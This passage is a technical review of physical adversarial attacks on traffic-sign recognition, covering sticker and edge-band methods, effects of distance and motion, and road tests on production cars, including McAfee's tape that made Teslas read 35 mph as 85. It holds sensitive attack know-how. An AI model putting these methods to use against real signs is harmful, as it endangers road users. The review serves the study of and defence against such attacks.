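A camera test by Pavlitska and colleagues suggests that a network's training data affects how often the attack works. They printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows the share of frames in which each network gave the attacker's chosen answer.

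| Design | Trained on | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

The same small design failed completely against the inconspicuous attack when trained on one dataset and resisted it almost completely when trained on the other. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that LISA's smaller size is the cause, since their version had 6,834 images and GTSRB has 51,839. But the attack had to be computed separately for each network, so chance differences between the resulting patterns may also have contributed. CNN-STN's jump from 0% to 100% is hard to explain otherwise.

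Evtimov and colleagues capped each LISA class at 500 training images, and only four classes reached the cap. One was "pedestrian crossing", LISA-CNN's most common wrong answer with both Etim's leaves and Etim and Szefer's rectangles. Merge had 213 images and yield had 197. If the later studies used a similar selection of images, these counts give some support to the idea that the network defaults to common classes when part of a sign is hidden.

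The earlier success rates for RP2 (15 out of 15), the plain rectangles and the leaves all come from LISA-CNN trained on LISA, the easiest combination in the table to attack. They show that these attacks can work, but they probably overestimate how often the attacks would succeed against a better-trained network.

RP2 fooled GTSRB-CNN in 28 of 32 drive-by frames, whereas the 2024 attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against the same design. The studies differed in their stickers, training and filming, and only the RP2 group used real photographs to compute its stickers and then adjusted them by hand. A low success rate may therefore mean that the attack was poor.

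That also applies to the general-purpose networks that resisted. Pavlitska and colleagues used the same attack settings for every network, and other settings might have worked better on MobileNetV2. They did not test any of the general-purpose networks on filmed footage. Stickers have fooled such networks in other studies. Eykholt and colleagues put a computed sticker on a microwave oven, and Inception-v3 classified the oven as a phone in nine of ten photographs. Volkswagen's ordinary stickers also worked against general-purpose networks.

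### A patch along the rim

Most stickers in these studies cover part of the sign's face, where a driver might notice them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *The Outline of Deception*. Their TSEP-Attack puts a narrow band around the edge of the sign and leaves the number or symbol clear.

A segmentation program first traces the sign's outline. The band's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, or about five pixels in their 128-pixel images, and it takes up less than 10% of the pixels on average. This sounds small, but a band around the edge is long. If a round sign filled the image and the whole band lay on its face, coverage would be

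$$1-(1-2\times0.04)^2\approx 15\%$$

That is close to the 18% that the effective stickers covered on average in Volkswagen's road test.

A neural network called a generator then produces the band's colours for each photograph. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{colour}}+g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{texture}}$$

The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's raw score for the true class, averaged over four randomly altered copies of the image. These alterations include rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes in scale, brightness and contrast. Minimising this loss lowers the true class's score without favouring any particular wrong class. The colour loss penalises differences in colour between the band and its surroundings, and the texture loss penalises differences in fine detail. The factor $g$ depends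 on the colour difference $\Delta E$ and stays near zero until the colours are close, because people hardly notice fine texture in a band of the wrong colour.

Ji and colleagues say they achieved their results "under limited query budgets". They gave every attack they compared the same number of training epochs (passes through the training images) and the same batch size. The main results come from 100 epochs with full access to the classifier, so this budget is little help in estimating how many times a black-box attacker would have to query a car's system.

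They tested the attack on 265 images of Chinese signs from 53 classes. For the digital test in the table, they computed the bands separately for each network, but they computed all the printed bands on GTSRB-CNN.

| Network | Highest success in the digital test | Success with printed images |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18 | 89.2% | 46.7% |
| ResNet50 | 80.1% | 51.7% |

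The digital figures are the highest that each attack reached on the test images during training, so they somewhat overstate the attacks' success. Still, GTSRB-CNN was no easier to fool than the general-purpose networks. This conflicts with the 2024 comparison, although attacks in that comparison had to make the network give one chosen answer, which is harder.

In a digital transfer test, bands computed on one network fooled others up to 74% of the time, but those computed on the three general-purpose networks seldom fooled GTSRB-CNN. Ji and colleagues transferred only images that had already fooled the original network, so these rates exclude attacks that failed there.

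For the physical test, they printed altered images on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, both head-on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four networks read the clean prints correctly. The attack's success changed little with angle but fell with distance. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so viewing it from 1.5 metres is like viewing a 60-centimetre sign from little more than four metres.

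The prints also made the attack easier because they showed the sign and the band together, perfectly aligned, whereas an attacker would have to fit a separate band to a metal sign. The generator makes a different band for each photograph, but a real sign can carry only one at a time. The 78.3% result shows that the bands still work after being printed and photographed at close range, but a test with one band on a full-sized sign would be much more convincing.

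### Why the edge can work when the centre matters most

A computed band can succeed at the rim, despite seemingly contrary results for plain and ordinary stickers, because it can add visual evidence that affects recognition as well as hide part of the image. Saxena and colleagues' blank square caused far more errors near the centre of the image than at its border. A blank square can do little except hide something, and the edge of an image usually has little worth hiding.

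In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) added a thin border around the outside of everyday photographs, so it covered no part of them. They computed one border pattern for all the photographs and compared its effect on ResNet-50 with the effects of a black border and a random-noise border.

| Border, two pixels wide | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
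| Black | 72.9% |
| Random noise | 67.6% |
| Computed | 0.4% |

Nearly all the damage came from the pattern. This is possible partly because ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions in the image before it computes the class scores, so strong evidence at the edge can outweigh weaker evidence in the middle. Maps of the regions that contributed most to the answer support this explanation, as these regions moved from the object to the border. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a black-box version that changes 3% to 5% of the pixels along the image's edge, again without covering the object's main features.

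However, blending with neighbouring pixels can weaken a thin pattern. With a computed border one pixel wide, accuracy was 10.5%, but it rose to 56.1% when Żołna and colleagues shrank the framed picture back to its original size, which blended the border with the pixels around it. With a border four pixels wide, the same step raised accuracy only from 0.1% to 1.2%. A band around the rim of a distant sign would blend in a similar way, which may be one reason why Ji and colleagues' attack weakened with distance.

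Unlike the empty border around a photograph, the rim of a road sign also carries useful information, namely the sign's shape and often a red ring. A continuous band can disturb the whole outline, while a square at one point of the border leaves most of it visible. Part of the TSEP-Attack's success may therefore come from hiding the outline. Ji and colleagues found that wider bands worked better, but a wider band both hides more of the sign and gives the pattern more room. They report no test with a plain or random band, which would show how much each effect contributes.

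### Separating the pattern from what it covers

With such a control, the calculation is simple. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on clean signs, $A_b$ the accuracy with a blank sticker and $A_c$ the accuracy with a computed one of the same shape in the same placement. Then

$$A_0-A_c=\underbrace{(A_0-A_b)}_{\text{covering}}+\underbrace{(A_b-A_c)}_{\text{pattern}}$$

The split is only approximate, because a blank sticker's colour can also add evidence. For Żołna's two-pixel border, the black border used as the blank accounts for 3.2 percentage points and the computed pattern for the other 72.5. The border covered nothing, so the 3.2 points cannot be due to covering.

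RP2's poster comes close to separating the effect of the pattern on a real sign from that of hiding part of the sign. It reproduced the whole stop sign with only a faint change to its colours, so the word and the octagon remained visible. It still fooled LISA-CNN, an easily fooled network, in every photograph and every frame, whereas a clean poster of the same kind never did.

For RP2's black and white rectangles, the effects of covering the sign and of the computed pattern are harder to separate because the researchers did not test other plain rectangles in the same regions. Covering may well explain much of why the network no longer recognised the stop sign, since Etim and Szefer fooled the same network design with a single black rectangle on a stop sign and no computed pattern. But plain rectangles mostly led to "pedestrian crossing", whereas RP2's gave the 45 mph limit in all 15 photographs.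 Hiding parts of a sign would be unlikely to lead so consistently to the one answer out of 17 that the attackers had chosen. The computation explains why the network gave that particular speed limit.

The benefit of a computed pattern probably depends on access to the model, since Pintor and colleagues' patches were much less able to produce the intended answer on networks they weren't designed for. The effect of covering a detail of the sign depends less on the network, so an ordinary sticker over the right detail may be a better choice for an attacker who knows nothing about a car's software and needs only some wrong answer.

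## What distance, viewing angle and motion do to a sticker attack

A sticker covers nearly the same share of a sign from any distance, but it fills more pixels as a car approaches. A sign of width $W$ at distance $d$ spans about

$$w=\frac{fW}{d}\cos\theta$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $\theta$ is the viewing angle. The table assumes a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a sign 0.6 metres wide and a sticker one fifth as wide. The sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The widths leave out the cosine.

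| Distance | Sign width | Sticker width | Viewing angle | Motion blur in a 10 ms exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 pixels | 6 pixels | 6° | 0.7 pixels |
| 20 m | 45 pixels | 9 pixels | 9° | 1.6 pixels |
| 10 m | 90 pixels | 18 pixels | 17° | 6 pixels |
| 5 m | 180 pixels | 36 pixels | 31° | 25 pixels |

The viewing angle matters little for most of a car's approach to the sign. Even at 10 metres, it makes the sign look only about 4% narrower. Distance matters much more, because a printed stripe must cover at least one pixel in the camera image to show up. A sticker with 12 narrow stripes could keep its pattern at 10 metres but would blend into plain grey at 30, whereas a single black block has no fine detail to lose.

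Motion blur also increases as the car gets closer. The sign's image lies $fs/d$ pixels from the centre of the picture, where $s$ is the sign's distance to the side, so it moves outwards faster and faster as $d$ shrinks. At speed $v$, an exposure of $t$ seconds smears it over about $fsvt/d^2$ pixels. The sticker's width in the image grows as $1/d$ but the blur grows as $1/d^2$, so in dim light a fine pattern may be sharpest partway through the approach. In daylight, an exposure of 1 millisecond would cut the blur to a tenth of what it is at 10 milliseconds.

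Printing errors weaken a pattern further, and a sign in front of a bright sky can come out very dark.

### Do adversarial signs fail as the camera moves?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that changes in distance and angle would largely protect cars. They used three standard methods to compute patterns that hid stop signs from YOLO, a detector that finds and names objects in one pass. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them.

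At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the pattern made almost no difference. But YOLO already missed most of the clean prints at that distance, which left few detections for an attack to prevent.

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, recording two frames per second. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but its results were otherwise similar for altered and clean prints. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over the frames and ignore the occasional error.

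None of their three methods prepares a pattern for more than one view. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, replied for OpenAI within days. An ordinary adversarial picture of a cat stopped fooling the classifier when he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, but a picture computed over many random sizes, rotations and shifts kept working under all of them. This disproved the general claim that a change of view defeats such patterns, but it did not settle the question for road signs, because Athalye had attacked a classifier with pictures of a cat.

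Eykholt and colleagues had meanwhile produced their RP2 stop signs, which fooled a classifier in most frames filmed from a car. They replied that Lu's group had tested detectors, whereas they had attacked classifiers. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) took up that distinction in October in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, on the RP2 group's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the clean ones.

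Lu and colleagues blamed the close cropping in the RP2 tests, and the geometry supports their explanation. RP2's classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the program would slightly enlarge a sign 30 pixels wide and shrink one 90 pixels wide. Apart from blur and lost detail, the classifier would receive much the same picture from 30 metres as from 10. Such a test gives little evidence of whether a pattern works at different sizes.

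A detector also places its boxes less exactly. Standard scoring accepts a box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can therefore be off by a third of its width to one side and still count. Lu and colleagues expected such shifts to disrupt a computed pattern, and the RP2 group's attacks did produce the chosen class less often when the group cropped the images more loosely.

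### Both groups fool a detector

By December 2017 both groups had patterns that worked on detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed patterns for the whole face of a stop sign by averaging over frames from 12 videos. They attached the printed patterns to a real sign and filmed it while driving by. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN still found the altered sign.

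| Pattern, print and background | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pattern, dark print, trees | 2 of 17 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Extreme pattern, dark print, trees | 0 of 17 | 4 of 14 | 8 of 11 |
| Extreme pattern, bright print, trees | 0 of 17 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Extreme pattern, dark print, sky | 14 of 27 | 3 of 13 | 26 of 27 |

In the same recordings, the detector found a smaller clean sign in 65% to 100% of the far frames and in all the other frames. In five further recordings against the sky, it also missed the clean sign in nearly every far and medium frame, so those recordings provide little evidence about the patterns.

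In July, the strongest attack on YOLO had worked only close up. Here, most of the patterns worked best from far away and failed near the sign, presumably because the lettering and outline are easier to make out up close. Moving either closer to the sign or farther from it can therefore make an attack fail.

When Lu and colleagues confined the pattern to a small, sticker-like region, it fooled the detector only occasionally, and then only on distant signs in edited images. *ShapeShifter*, a 2018 attack on Faster R-CNN, also relied on changes that people would probably notice.

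The RP2 group did better with stickers. They announced their first results in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) and explained the method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, a pattern has to keep the probability of "stop sign" low in every box, so the method minimises the highest one:

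$$J_d=\max_{s,b}P(s,b,\text{stop sign})$$

Early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random while computing later ones. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom.

| Detector and setting | Frames without a detected stop sign, poster | Frames without a detected stop sign, stickers |
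|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

They had computed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the last two rows show how well the patterns transferred to a detector they weren't made for. The low sticker figure in the final row also brings the two groups' results closer together, because Lu's unsuccessful small patterns targeted Faster R-CNN, and the successful stickers seldom hid a sign from that detector outdoors either.

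These percentages count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. The recordings also began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. At that distance, a full-sized American stop sign would be about 125 pixels wide with the camera in the example above, and a car at 50 km/h would pass it two thirds of a second later. A driverless car would have to detect the sign much earlier to brake in time. In their post *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) noted that the detectors found the sign only from 3 to 4 feet away, too late to stop. That is a serious failure over the distance they filmed, but the recordings don't show whether the detectors would have found the sign at 30 metres.

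Lu's group was right that success against a classifier does not carry over to a detector, and that a fixed pattern is fragile. But its broader reassurance was overturned within a few months, partly by the group's own experiments.

### What a share of detected frames leaves out

*Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) tested a detector and a classifier together from a moving car. The researchers mounted a GoPro behind the windscreen and drove towards the signs at about 10 mph (16 km/h), starting some 80 feet (24 metres) away. The camera recorded 30 frames per second at 2,704 by 1,520 pixels, and the program processed every fifth frame. The signs were posters 30 inches (76 centimetres) across with the adversarial pattern printed in, so the test did not involve separate stickers.

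The group later published different figures in the full *DARTS* paper, where each is an average of three runs.

| Printed sign | Detected frames read as the chosen class, first report | Same measure, full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs | 95.74% | 92.82% |
| Altered logos | 56.60% | 52.50% |
| Custom signs made from blank discs | 95.24% | 96.51% |

The first report gives no frame counts, but its percentages are consistent with counts as small as 45 of 47, 30 of 53 and 20 of 21. One approach to the sign at that speed takes about five and a half seconds, enough for roughly 33 processed frames. A difference of a few percentage points could therefore come from one or two frames.

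The denominator also needs care. Sitawarin and colleagues define the success rate as

$$\text{drive-by success}=\frac{\text{frames in which the system misreads the sign}}{\text{frames in which the system detects the sign}}$$

The published success rate excludes frames in which the detector finds nothing. These are likely to be the distant ones, where the pattern may be too small to work. Suppose the program processes 33 frames, detects an altered logo in the nearest 10 and classifies it as a stop sign in 9 of them. The published rate would be 90%, although the program detected a false stop sign in only 27% of the 33 frames, all of them late in the approach.

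With a real traffic sign, the same formula can also understate the harm. If the pattern stops the detector from finding the sign, the car misses it, but the formula doesn't count the frame as a successful attack. To separate these cases, a study would have to report detections and readings at each distance, for both the altered sign and a clean one.

The choice of signs raised the rates too. The group printed only two examples of each kind, chosen because they had done well in simulation. The altered traffic signs made the classifier read one speed limit as another, which may be an easy error to cause. The full paper reports only the best sign of each kind for a second classifier, which the attackers had not used to compute the patterns, so two of its three transfer results are higher than the results on the original classifier.

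### Patches tested with a matched camera

*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) varied distance, patch size and placement in a single experiment. It used a QCar, a small research vehicle with a front camera.

They first tried to remove a common source of error, the difference between training images and what a car's camera records. They took background pictures with the QCar's camera, corrected the lens distortion and pasted in GTSRB signs at random positions and sizes. Then they put the distortion back so the signs looked as they would through that lens. They also matched each sign to a background of similar brightness. They trained two versions of the detector YOLOv5 on these images, a larger one to compute the patches and a smaller one to run on the car.

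The patches are "naturalistic" because an image generator draws them. The attacker adjusts the generator's input, rather than individual pixels, until the picture lowers the detector's confidence in "stop". The calculation also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which makes the patch smoother and easier to print. The team started from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, and compared the results with plain white and black squares.

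Each test lasted 15 seconds, with the car and sign stationary. The table shows the change in confidence for the large patches, averaged over three placements. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the last column is the average for the three naturalistic patches.

| Distance | Clean sign | White square | Black square | Naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
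| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

At the two shortest distances, the naturalistic patches did slightly more harm than the plain squares. From 0.45 metres onwards, at least one plain square did at least as much harm as the naturalistic patches. Even the strongest attack left an average confidence of about 0.42, so the detector may still have reported the sign in most frames.

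The small patches give clearer evidence that the pattern mattered. At 0.30 metres, plain small squares hardly changed the detector's confidence, while the naturalistic ones lowered it by 0.13 to 0.22. At 0.38 metres, the largest drop was 0.04, so the benefit of the pattern had almost disappeared.

D’Urso and colleagues explain the decline by the smaller number of pixels, but their own figures suggest that this is not the whole reason. At 0.30 metres, a small patch fills about 6.3% of the picture and a large one 14.2%. Moving the large patch back to 0.45 metres reduces its area in the picture to

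$$14.2\%\times\left(\frac{0.30}{0.45}\right)^2\approx 6.3\%$$

which is the same as the small patch close up. Yet the small naturalistic patches clearly outdid plain squares at 0.30 metres, and the large ones had no advantage at 0.45. Perhaps the detector relied on different features when the whole sign looked smaller, or the patterns happened to suit one particular size.

The individual measurements varied with placement, but the averages don't show by how much. The experiment also didn't test motion blur, because nothing moved. Still, the plain squares were a useful control, since without them most of the drop at 0.60 metres could have been mistaken for an effect of the pattern.

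### Why coarse stickers work over a longer range

Several of these experiments suggest that coarse patterns lose less of their effect than fine ones when the distance changes. In Lu's first study, patterns computed for a sign classifier were coarser than those computed for YOLO, and one of the coarser patterns had its strongest effect at the longer distance. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the altered prints and 67% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% and 30%.

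Eykholt and colleagues found the same when they attacked YOLO v2. Their original size penalty produced pixelated patterns that lost strength with distance. They replaced it with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}|+|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}|$$

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so it is high for a checkerboard and low for a plain block, which differs only at its edges. Penalising it gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away. The stickers still failed in poor light, at sharp angles and from too far away, when the camera could make out only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering. They also did badly close up, once part of the sign was out of the frame.

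Large, plain stickers that cover an important detail should therefore stay effective longest. Volkswagen's ordinary stickers were of this kind, and they kept most networks from reading four of the five signs during drives that began 50 metres away. Those drives used classifiers, however, so they did not test whether a detector would have found the signs.

Newer tests often cover much shorter distances. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of two printed RP2 bars covering about 19% of a speed limit sign. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances, the longest only 4.6 metres, and gave each photograph to four ordinary networks, which misread the sign in 10 of the 16 cases.

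Small stickers, fine patterns and patterns computed for a single view work over a much shorter range, often only near the sign. If they start to work only in the last few metres, the car has probably already read the sign correctly. Whether that earlier reading protects the car depends on how its software combines frames and whether it keeps a recognised sign in memory.

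## Tests on the sign recognition of production cars

Car makers keep their sign recognition software secret, so researchers have to test whether a sticker fools a production car by putting up a sign, driving past and watching the dashboard. Few have done so. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, computed altered signs on one classifier and found that they also fooled a production car's sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large comparison and tested four recent cars in the same way.

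### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, they do not reveal which four, and call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

The group tested attacks that hide a sign, so that the car does not report it. They chose three published methods that had hidden signs in physical tests from models they were not computed on: the detector version of RP2, a 2019 method called SIB and a 2022 method called FTE. None had public code, so the group rebuilt all three. In the original papers' set-ups, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Because the group had no access to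 the cars' own models, they computed each patch once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patches also working on the cars' models.

The tests used a stop sign and a 25 mph sign on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres away, too far to recognise even a sign without stickers, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit on the roof. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car passes it. The cars show a new speed limit only once they are halfway past the sign, because that is where the limit starts to apply.

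The table shows the number of drives in which a patch hid the sign. Each attack had six drives per function, three with each version of the patch.

| Car and sign | Clean sign shown | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
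| C4, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The attacks worked in 6 of 90 drives, or 6.7%. In the original papers, the same methods succeeded against unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average.

All six successes were against C2's stop sign recognition. The RP2 patch computed on Faster R-CNN and the SIB patch computed on YOLO v5 hid the stop sign every time, although the original papers had reported transfer rates of only 18.9% for RP2 and 46.1% for SIB. On this function, C2 was easier to fool than research models. Wang and colleagues speculate that the maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, making it more likely to dismiss a doubtful sign, or that the car may use an older network. FTE had the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

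With only three drives per patch, a patch that hides a sign in half of all drives would still fail all three times in one test out of eight. Chance could explain one or two of the 28 failures in 30 tests, but not all of them. More drives would have introduced changes in light, since testing one car already took over two hours.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. The estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by the five brands, but the group tested only one model from each of four. The press release from UC Irvine (2025) also goes further than the car tests. It describes systems that detect nonexistent signs or miss real ones, but the group did not try to make any of the cars detect a nonexistent sign, and never made one miss a speed limit sign.

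### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To test this, they parked a car, showed it a clean sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did.

The group calls this design spatial memorisation, because the car forgets a sign at a certain place and not after a certain time. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object for three seconds at most after the camera loses it. On a normal approach, spatial memorisation works like this:

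1. The camera recognises the sign at some point on the approach. One second in view is enough.
2. The car stores the type of sign and its position.
3. If the camera then loses the sign, the stored entry remains.
4. When the car reaches the stored position, a stop sign disappears from the display, or a new speed limit appears on it.

To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign if it recognises it even once. A patch that fails at 25 metres therefore does not hide the sign, even if it works from 20 metres onwards. For the same reason, a false sign has to be recognised only once.

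Many of the stickers in earlier studies make the car misread a real sign as a different one. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the cars, but they point out that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the car keeps its first reading, the sticker has to work from far away. If the latest reading counts, an early correct reading would give no protection, and a sticker on a speed limit sign would have to work only in the last few metres, where many small stickers do best.

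### From frames to outcomes

Most studies report the share of frames in which an attack works. Wang and colleagues convert this into an estimate of what a car with spatial memorisation would do. They call the measure for hiding attacks SysHA and the one for appearing attacks, which create a false sign, SysAA:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

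Here $d$ is the distance at which the detector normally starts to find the sign, split into $n$ segments, and $f^{\,i}$ is the share of frames in segment $i$ in which the attack works. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to store it. The exponent divides these chances evenly among the segments. The first formula gives the probability that the attack works every time, and the second gives the probability that it works at least once. For the same values of $f^{\,i}$, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, since an attack that works every time also works at least once.

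Suppose a car approaches a sign for five seconds and needs one second to store it.

| Share of frames in which the attack works | Average | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every second | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% in every second | 80% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 100% in four seconds, 0% in one | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same average, but the hiding attack works a third of the time in one and never in the other.

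The group then printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors on the detectors they had been computed for. The SysHA figures in the last row are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
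| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average of all distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but poorly between 5 and 15 metres, while FTE worked poorly between 10 and 20 metres. Either range gives a car time to detect the sign and store it. On six detectors the attacks were not computed for, the three methods worked in 39.1% of frames on average, but their average SysHA was only 12.6%.

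False signs were much more effective than hiding patches. SIB can produce both. On the detector it was designed for, its false sign worked in only about a third as many frames as its hiding patch, but the false sign's SysAA was 87.6%, almost double the hiding patch's SysHA. On unfamiliar detectors, SysAA was 64.2% and SysHA was 12.4%.

These measures depend heavily on the storage time. The parking roof test showed that one second is enough, but not whether a tenth of a second would also be enough. For RP2 at 35 mph, the formula gives about 20% if the car needs one second and almost zero if it needs a tenth of a second.

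The formula also assumes that the chances to store the sign are independent, which is doubtful for a printed patch. Suppose that, depending on the light, a patch works throughout half of all approaches and not at all in the others. It would work in 50% of frames on average and hide the sign in half of the approaches, but the formula with five chances gives 3%. C2's results look more like this case, since they were the same in all three drives for every patch. SysHA therefore probably underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed, and SysAA probably overestimates how often attacks produce false signs.

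### What memory does not explain

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation, in which a car stores the signs it has detected, may be one major factor in the attacks' low success rate on the cars. It cannot explain why C1 resisted every attack tried on it, because C1 has no such memory. C2 does have it, and was the only car that an attack fooled. At least for stop signs, whether a patch transferred to the car's own model seems to have mattered more than whether the car stored detected signs.

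The 5 mph test speed on the parking roof also made signs harder to hide, so the same patches might do better on a road. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but only two at 35 mph. If a patch works 90% of the time and the car needs one second to store a sign, the formula predicts that the sign stays hidden in 24% of the slow approaches and 82% of the fast ones. The difference in speed also weakens the support that the theory gets from the similarity between the 12.6% calculated for unfamiliar detectors and the 6.7% measured on the cars. The group calculated the first figure for normal road speeds, and it would be lower at 5 mph.

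Maps are an unlikely explanation for the failures, since no map would show temporary signs on a car park roof.

### A strip of tape in 2020

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published the best-known test of a sticker on a production car, after 18 months of work on cameras from Mobileye, a leading supplier of driver-assistance systems. The team had computed stickers that made a webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign. The same approach made two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Both cars used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, part of Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware.

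The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers, and the cars kept misreading the sign. Eventually one strip of black electrical tape about two inches (5 centimetres) long was enough. It lengthened one stroke of the 3, and many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered.

The tape counts as an ordinary sticker, though finding it took computed stickers and repeated trials. It covered far less than 1% of the sign, compared with about 18% for the effective stickers in Volkswagen's road test. It added a bit of black that presumably made the 3 look more like an 8, and it hid almost nothing. As with C2, the production system was easier to fool than the laboratory one, which had needed four stickers in specific places.

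The misreading could change the car's speed. On these Teslas, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the limit the car had read. When the driver did this after the car had read 85, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked well before it reached 85. This is direct evidence for the fourth premise of a realistic threat, that a misreading can change how a car drives, but only when the driver asks for the new speed and does not check it.

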